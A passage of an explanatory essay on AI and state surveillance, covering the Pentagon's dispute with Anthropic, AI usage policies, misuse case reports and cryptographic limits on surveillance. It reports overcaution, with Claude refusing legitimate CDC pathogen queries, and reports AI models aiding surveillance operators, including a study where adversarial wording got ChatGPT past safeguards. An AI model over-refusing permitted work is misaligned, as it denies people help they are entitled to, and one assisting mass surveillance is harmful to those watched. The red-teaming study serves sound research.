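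OpenAI's added clause addresses purchased data, which American law barely restricts, so it is more than a promise to obey the law. But how much it protects Americans depends heavily on the word "intentionally". An analyst who searches a city's phone records for one foreign agent will also collect the movements of thousands of Americans, and the department could say it never intended to watch them. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei, whose company had lost the work that OpenAI had just won, called the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

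A single company's limits on surveillance only bind a government that cannot easily buy a similar model elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal had little direct effect on what the department could do, because it could find other suppliers. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He said it was putting OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks with minimal disruption.

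### What Judge Lin decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled mainly for Anthropic on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without commenting publicly, but Lin held that it had not proved this.

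She also rejected the security argument. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin thought Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had given it a chance to respond, as the Fifth Amendment required. The designation also broke the law Hegseth had invoked, which does not let him bar contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

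The ruling does not make the department buy Claude or accept any limit on surveillance. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she also did not settle whether a company's decisions about how customers may use its technology are protected speech. A company that quietly refused a surveillance contract and never criticised the government might therefore have a weaker case than Anthropic did.

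### The separate case in Washington

The other lawsuit concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive and that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

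The judges were concerned with how Anthropic designs Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company trains the model to refuse some tasks, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build further refusals into later versions. This does not contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model already in use. However, the department and its cloud suppliers do test each new version before approving it.

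The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in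 three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

If the September ruling stands, it will matter to companies other than Anthropic. A government that wants to spy on its opponents would see a model that refuses to help as a product that might fail when needed. Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier's principled refusals could be grounds for excluding it.

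### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The department maintains that an elected government, not a company, decides how to use a lawful tool. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, filed a brief on the government's side in Washington. In a statement from the institute, senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

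This objection is strongest in an emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. For example, an analyst responding to the pathogen warning at midnight might want Claude to search the phone locations of millions of Americans. The analyst would have to reach an executive who knew less about the threat than he did and whom voters could not remove. Another company might use the same power to block a lawful operation for worse reasons, such as protecting its sales in China.

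In practice, "all lawful uses" means all uses that the department's own lawyers consider lawful until a court disagrees. Courts rarely get to decide, because people seldom learn that an agency has searched their data. The department's assurance that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal did not cover purchased data. The two sides would therefore have read Anthropic's clause differently, and their main disagreement was over who would interpret it.

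Anthropic gave two reasons for its surveillance limit. The first was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. This is a technical concern, and a good reason to listen to the developer, which knows more than its customers about how its model fails. The second was that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance" in ways existing law does not address. The sale of location data without a warrant supports this claim. But whether the law should be stricter is a political question, and building a good language model gives a company no special authority to answer it.

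The limit also protected only Americans. The same policy allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and made no equivalent promise to the other 96% of the world's people.

Civil-liberties groups took Anthropic's side in court without endorsing contracts as the solution. The ACLU and CDT backed a temporary halt to the Washington designation in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that the government should not punish companies for refusing to help with mass surveillance, and that people's privacy should not depend on what a few powerful people decide. The people under surveillance do not sign the contract, usually cannot read it, and have no obvious way to enforce it. A new chief executive could also drop the limits. Congress could instead write them into a law that covered every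 supplier and that courts could enforce, but it has not yet even restricted the government's data purchases.

### What the companies tell their models

A company can try to control how its model is used for surveillance by writing a usage policy for customers, monitoring what they do, and training the model to refuse. The government version of Claude has very little monitoring. The monitoring system records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore has to rely on the usage policy and the model's own behaviour.

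AI companies' usage policies are fairly specific. Much like the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's policy forbids social scoring, building face-recognition databases without consent, and using personal traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also forbids police from using real-time facial recognition to identify people in public. Anthropic's standard policy bans tracking people without their consent, predictive policing, and identifying content for governments to censor.

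The rules for the models themselves are broader. In the "constitution" it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Because AI could replace the soldiers and officials that rulers have depended on, Claude should see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse, as a soldier might. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, lists persecution and mass surveillance among the severe harms that the company's models must never facilitate.

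The "all lawful uses" standard would let a model help the Chinese Communist Party watch its critics, because Chinese law allows this. Anthropic's test of legitimacy would rule it out, because no independent court or press can hold the party to account. But a model that applies this test has to make a political judgement about its user's government. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

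### How the rules work in practice

A model receives a request but usually cannot check who is making it or why. A database that links people's names, phones and home addresses looks much the same whether a hospital or a secret police force has ordered it. An operator can also split the work of building a surveillance system into dozens of ordinary programming tasks, none of which would alarm a careful engineer.

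This leads to mistakes in both directions. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency needs to ask about dangerous pathogens, so a refusal that would be sensible for most users could slow the response to an outbreak. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The surveillance cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report contain more serious failures. Claude's work on Mali's phone-monitoring platform, the files on religious leaders and the messages to possible Uyghur informants all conflicted with the company's published rules. The same report describes a Russian-linked espionage group that used Claude throughout its operations. The group took over WhatsApp accounts, copied their conversations in bulk, and gained access to people's live camera streams. Its targets included at least two former high-level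 Ukrainian officials.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but the operators had often done a lot of work by then. Account bans are also imperfect because attackers can use other people's accounts. One attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim for about three weeks. The cases cannot show what share of surveillance requests Claude refuses, because an operator who gives up after the first refusal is unlikely to become a case study.

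Only one case of misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may explain why they were so rarely misused. The operators also may not have needed such capable models, since cheaper ones can easily sort conversations and build databases.

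### Surveillance requests to ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested whether ChatGPT would refuse to help with surveillance by sending 110 requests to the public version between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of task, including planning camera networks, finding individuals and writing surveillance software. Half were in plain language and half used adversarial wording meant to get past the model's safeguards. Hussain read every answer and scored it manually.

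ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 adversarial ones (73%). For example, it answered a plain request for the technical specifications of a hidden audio surveillance network in an apartment. Sometimes it refused but then supplied instructions or working code. It rarely mentioned OpenAI's policies or suggested an approach that would better protect privacy.

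The two sets of requests were about different scenarios, so the two figures do not show how much the adversarial wording helped. Even if the scenarios had been equivalent, a gap of seven answers out of 55 could easily be due to chance. Hussain also warns that the percentages describe only these 110 requests. Some could have come from a legitimate user. An airport, for example, might want a face-recognition system that works across several cameras. Eighteen requests concerned disinformation and censorship instead of watching people. Most of the plain requests asked for a single paragraph, so "substantive" help could still be far short of a working system.

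Still, 33 answers to plain requests show that users needed no special skill to get help with many surveillance tasks. Repeated attempts make refusals even less effective as a safeguard. If a model refused nine requests in ten and attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Even so, only a company that monitors the whole account can notice the repeated attempts and stop the user.

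### Whether models have authoritarian leanings

A model asked to judge whether power is legitimate might be biased. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the EU, Russia and the United States for authoritarian attitudes. The tests used questions from 15 psychological surveys, 120 situations in which the model had to choose how to act, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics.

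Every model agreed with a substantial share of the authoritarian statements in the surveys, but expressed such views much less often in realistic tasks, where the estimated rates for two of the Russian models were 1.0% and 1.9%. Models from authoritarian countries did not give more authoritarian answers than the others.

Rates this low are hard to measure because another AI model judged the answers, and its false positives could outnumber the real cases. The researchers corrected for this with

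p = (q − F) / (T − F)

where p is the true share of authoritarian answers, q the share that the judge flagged, T the share of authoritarian answers that it correctly flags, and F the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If a judge flagged 5% of answers, with T at 84% and F at 4%, the true share would be only 1.25%.

The benchmark is only indirectly relevant to surveillance because it measures attitudes and political writing. A model that disagrees with every authoritarian statement might still write code for a secret police force. The benchmark's definition of authoritarianism also includes a strong attachment to traditional social norms, which many people have without supporting dictatorship.

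Its most useful finding is that a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of the 17 models give more authoritarian answers. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user types a question. When a surveillance agency is the operator, it writes those instructions. A model's default attitudes offer the public little protection if the operator can change them so easily.

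### Why bans do not reach open models

Apart from the model's training, all of a company's controls depend on the model running on computers the company controls or under a contract it can cancel. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's numerical parameters for anyone to download. The developer cannot then see what users ask, close their accounts or withdraw their copies. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the original training is not a lasting safeguard either. A licence may forbid surveillance, but a foreign security service has little reason to fear a lawsuit for breaking it.

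Mali's platform could outlast Anthropic's ban on the consultant who built it because the model that writes its dossiers runs on the intelligence service's own computers. In a similar Chinese case, Hussain writes, OpenAI banned accounts in February 2025 that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring protests abroad. OpenAI's investigators believed that the tool itself ran on Llama, an open model from Meta.

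In both cases the operators used a commercial model for the harder work of building the system and an open one for the repetitive work of running it. This gives companies some influence, mainly while the system is being built. A ban in the first week might delay a small intelligence service by months, especially if it has few programmers, but one imposed after the system is finished only makes repairs and improvements harder. The delay from an early ban will shrink as open models get better at programming.

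If companies published fewer open models, fewer agencies could run one privately, but researchers and small businesses would lose access too, and nobody can recall the models already in circulation. Large states can also train their own models. Unlike refusals, commercial monitoring can expose a surveillance system to outsiders. If the Malian consultant had used an open model for everything, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and nothing to report.

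## Technical designs that limit what the watchers can see

An AI company's refusals don't constrain an agency that runs a model on its own computers. Engineers can also build limits into the database itself, so that no official can search it alone and each search reveals only the answer to an approved question. Bostrom suggests a safeguard of this kind, requiring several independent bodies to agree before his surveillance system can operate. Cryptographers have built and tested some of the parts, but nobody has combined them into a system that finds people planning mass murder.

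### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog, one of the paper's examples, can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents, whereas a guard who opens the bag learns far more than he needs to.

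The bundling problem arises when sharing one piece of information also reveals others. For example, a customer who shows a driving licence to prove her age also reveals her name and address. The copy problem is that someone who hands over data loses control of what the recipient does with it. Hiring an inspector to watch the recipient creates a "recursive oversight" problem, since the inspector also sees the data and could misuse it.

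Trask and colleagues divide a solution into five components:

- Input privacy lets someone process data without seeing it, as a postal service delivers a sealed letter.
- Output privacy stops the recipient of a result from working backwards to the data behind it.
- Input verification shows that the data came from a trusted source.
- Output verification shows that the computer really did the agreed calculation.
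- Flow governance settles who can change the rules.

In theory, existing techniques can perform any calculation on data without decrypting them, but some need a great deal of computing even for simple tasks. If encryption made a language model a thousand times as expensive to run (an invented figure), processing a year of one person's speech would cost $770 instead of 77 cents, more than five times what Bostrom allowed per person for his whole system. Designs built to answer only one narrow question are much cheaper to run.

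### Searching phone records without reading them

The FBI once caught one of the bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits by asking which phones had been near three banks when each was robbed. It obtained records of about 150,000 phones and found one that had been near all three robberies. But it also received the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders, and outsiders do not know whether it kept them.

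Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, designed a way to run this search without exposing the bystanders. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, described the design in detail and made it faster. Several government agencies have to take part, for example the police, a court and a privacy regulator.

Each agency has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it. A repository holds the phone numbers, each encrypted with the public keys of all the agencies. The encryption is randomized, so the same phone number looks different every time it appears, and nobody can yet tell which records match.

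Once the agencies agree which sets to compare, each in turn removes its own layer of encryption from every record and adds a new layer with a temporary key. The other agencies' layers stay in place, so no agency sees a phone number. Because the new encryption has no random element, two records of the same phone have identical codes after every agency has taken its turn. The agencies can then look for codes that appear in all three sets.

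This works because the order of the new layers makes no difference. Each agency raises the number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime p:

(mᵃ)ᵇ = (mᵇ)ᵃ (mod p)

Suppose the phone number m is 5, the secret powers a and b are 3 and 7, and p is 23. Applying 3 and then 7 gives 10 and then 14, while applying 7 and then 3 gives 17 and then 14. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can find them by trial and error.

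If many more codes match than the agencies expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can ever decrypt the results of that search. Otherwise, all the agencies remove their temporary layers of encryption from the matching codes only. They learn which phone numbers were near all three banks, how large the sets were, and how much they overlapped. With three servers and 150,000 records, the improved version took 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 for the original.

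The same researchers adapted the method to chains of phone contacts. If everyone has 30 contacts, there are 27,000 people (30³) three steps from a suspect. The protocol collects these people's numbers in encrypted form in under two minutes, and the agencies can then look for the few who also appear in another set, such as phones near a crime. This could have greatly reduced what the NSA's bulk phone records programme exposed, but it would not have helped the programme find more plots.

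The design protects only people whose records do not match, so it would not help a courier who happened to visit all three banks. Screening everybody has the same weakness on a larger scale. If a system wrongly flags 8 million people, encryption can hide everyone else's records, but investigators still have to look at those 8 million.

A dishonest agency could also cheat by adding a made-up set containing only a journalist's number to the repository, since anyone can encrypt a number with the public keys. If the agency compared that set with the phones at a secret meeting, a match would reveal that she was there. Input verification is supposed to prevent this, for instance by requiring the phone company's digital signature on every set. The company also still has the original records in readable form, so the protocol offers little protection if the police can demand or buy them.

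Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, answer colleagues who think such designs are naive. One objection is that a compliant court could set the limit on matches so high that a search decrypted everything. They accept this as a reasonable view of how surveillance works now, but argue that voters and courts could demand something better. They also take seriously the danger that officials will cite a narrow result as proof that mass surveillance in general is harmless. Agencies that come to depend on privacy-preserving searches of call records may also resist a future phone network that creates no such records.

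### Sharing a key among several bodies

In this protocol every agency must cooperate, so a single refusal stops the search. A less rigid rule would require, say, any three of five bodies to agree. Threshold secret sharing makes this possible. A computer hides the key s in the equation of a curve,

y = s + ax + bx²

where a and b are random, and gives each body one point on the curve. Three points are enough to work out the curve and therefore s. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two bodies acting together learn nothing.

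Suppose each body has a 10% chance of being under the control of someone who wants to misuse the system, independently of the others. Misuse requires at least three captured bodies:

10(0.1³)(0.9²) + 5(0.1⁴)(0.9) + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

This is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one body decides alone. But the rule must also let proper searches through. The table assumes each body also has an independent 10% chance of being unreachable or wrongly refusing when a proper request arrives.

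| Rule | Chance that misuse is possible | Chance that a proper search fails |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five bodies to agree makes misuse extremely unlikely but would block two in five urgent searches. Requiring only three of the five would still make misuse less likely than relying on a single body, and would block fewer urgent searches.

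These figures depend heavily on the five bodies being independent. If one government appoints all five and would fill them with loyalists if it turned abusive, a 10% chance of an abusive government means at least a 10% chance of misuse, and the extra keys add almost no protection. Even a 5% chance that a government captures all five at once, with the bodies otherwise independent as before, raises the total risk to about 5.8%, nearly seven times the original figure. The risk also accumulates the longer the system runs. If the 0.86% risk arose afresh every year, the chance of misuse at some point in 50 years would be about 35%.

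### Logs that nobody can secretly rewrite

An auditor who arrives months after a search needs a reliable record of it. In a tamper-evident log, software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If each entry in an agency's search log includes the hash of the previous entry, changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. If the agency gives the latest hash to a court and a newspaper each day, an auditor can recalculate the chain and see whether anyone has altered the earlier entries since. Adding random padding to each entry keeps the hashes from revealing anything about the searches, so the agency can publish them during a secret investigation and let auditors read the entries later.

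Such a log proves that the entries existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed or removed them, but not that they are true or complete. For example, an officer can look up his former wife and give "terrorism" as the reason. The log also would not have exposed the unrecorded filtering of Americans' messages under Section 702, because it would have preserved the incomplete record.

Designers can close part of this gap by programming the key holders' computers to release their shares only after a request appears in the log. A search that skips the log then fails, unless someone has a readable copy of the data elsewhere. Feigenbaum and Ford also propose publishing statistics on how often agencies use each power and eventually notifying the people those agencies targeted.

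Oversight bodies can also use private computation. *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2022) applies a form of private matching to Section 702 surveillance to estimate how much the agencies collect incidentally. This is hard to count directly without exposing the messages to more people.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Phone records show who was where, but a plot is more likely to appear in what people write and send. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decrypt a message, so the company running the service cannot scan it. Client-side scanning gets around this by checking the content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption.

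Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) set out a carefully engineered system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that American users uploaded to iCloud. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and other child safety organisations would supply hashes of such images. Before uploading a photo, an iPhone would calculate its hash, using a method that gives the same hash even if someone crops the picture slightly or removes the colour. The phone would then compare the hash with the list through private matching, without telling the user the result.

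The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to each upload. Threshold secret sharing would prevent Apple from opening any voucher until an account had thirty matches, a threshold that Apple set. Apple employees would then check low-resolution copies of the matching pictures, close the account and report the user to NCMEC. Apple claimed that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, Pinkas confirmed that the system could reveal nothing about the user's other photos.

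*Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, by Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, notes that critics largely did not question the security proofs but objected to the trust users had to place in Apple's staff. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a report by Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers, made the fullest case against client-side scanning. The software would search for anything on its list of images, so a government that wanted to find dissidents might only have to get pictures of protest leaders added. Outsiders could not inspect the original images because possessing them is a crime.

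Apple planned to use only hashes supplied by organisations in at least two countries. Abelson and colleagues reply that governments can collude, and ask what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app linked to Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Apple also suggested that an outside organisation could audit the list, but according to Canetti and colleagues it never specified how. Users also could not check that every phone had received the same list.

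The matching was open to attack. Within 48 hours after Apple's hashing code was published, people had made innocent-looking pictures with the same hashes as other images. An attacker could send a victim thirty pictures made to match the list, although Apple's second hash and human review might show they were harmless.

In 2009 China required all new PCs to include a program called Green Dam. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. Its code was so faulty that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

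In late 2022, Apple dropped its plan to scan iPhone photos for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to Cult of Mac. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023) quotes a letter in which Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the company could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". He added that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", as quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection*. Apple also had a commercial reason to drop an unpopular plan, but its criticism carries weight because it had designed the system and defended it in 2021.

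Finding plotters would be harder than finding these images. Apple's software looked for copies of known pictures, but a new plan would not be on any list. The threshold of thirty matches was suited to catching collectors of abuse images, whereas a careful attacker might send only one revealing message. A scanner would have to judge what people mean. Abelson and colleagues mention that the European police agency Europol used a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, and they expect that scanning everyone's phone for such words would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. A language model would understand context better, but the rarity of plotters would still be a problem, and most phones could not run the most capable models.

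### The European dispute over private messages

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". It would have let courts or independent authorities order messaging companies to scan private content, including content with end-to-end encryption. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position in November 2023 that excluded end-to-end encrypted content from scanning. In October 2025, Denmark, which was chairing the Council of member governments, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

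The following month, the Council adopted a position that did not explicitly require companies to scan. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) thought the text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily", by rewarding those that scanned or penalising those that did not.

Companies can already choose to scan messages that lack end-to-end encryption, under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and in July the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against reviving it, with 92 abstentions. Later that month the EU reinstated it until 3 April 2028, through what *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, calls a procedural trick.

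By the start of December 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Encryption cannot settle their remaining dispute, which is whether to allow mass or only targeted surveillance of everything else people send privately. The Council wanted companies to be free to scan all their users, while the Parliament wanted searches only of individual users, with a judge's approval, and only for known images.

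Talks on 29 September failed partly over "search plans", in which companies would describe their scanning technology and safeguards. Even the German government was unsure what the term meant. heise online's *Chat scanning* reports that a Council paper of 27 November offered to accept orders aimed at individual users or specific parts of a service, but in addition to permanent voluntary scanning rather than instead of it. The Council hoped to finish the negotiations on 8 December.

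More than 600 scientists from 34 countries backed the Parliament's approach in an open letter reported by TechRadar's *Chat Control*. They wrote that nobody can yet build a system that detects new abuse images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. If software wrongly flagged 2% of a billion daily messages, reviewers would have 20 million false alarms a day. Spending a minute on each would take about 42,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

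The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights online abuse images, dismisses some of the technical objections as misconceptions. It also argues that the problem is too large for investigators to search only known suspects. That argument has some force, because such a search misses offenders whom nobody suspects yet, and it would also miss a first-time attacker planning a massacre.

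### Which abuses cryptography can stop

Cryptography is most useful against an official who acts alone or in secret. If the keys were shared, a police officer could not look up his former wife without persuading several other bodies, and a thief who copied the database could not read it. Cryptography also prevents excess disclosure, so an approved search for a bank robber need not give the police the numbers of 149,999 other people.

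The protocol gives much less protection against a government that acts through the law. If a parliament banned demonstrations, all five key holders could lawfully approve a search for phones that had been near three demonstrations. The protocol would find regular protesters as efficiently as it finds robbers. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" for this reason, and say that anyone who describes an information flow as ideal should be asked "ideal for whom". If the target list is secret, the government may not need a new law to change it.

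A government can also threaten the key holders. Putting some of them in other countries would make this harder, but few governments would let a foreign body block a search for a terrorist.

Software updates are another way around the keys. French and Dutch police broke into Encrochat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, by taking over its update server and sending users a doctored version. The police had good reason, but a government with worse motives could use the same method to replace a surveillance system's safeguards after they had passed every inspection. Outsiders could check for this if the operators published their code and let auditors confirm which version was running, but intelligence agencies are unlikely to agree to that.

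Key holders who saw such a takeover coming could defend against it only by destroying their shares of the key. Under the three-of-five rule, three of them would have to do this to leave too few shares to rebuild the key. The new government could still order phone companies to start collecting again, but it could not read the old records unless someone had kept another copy.
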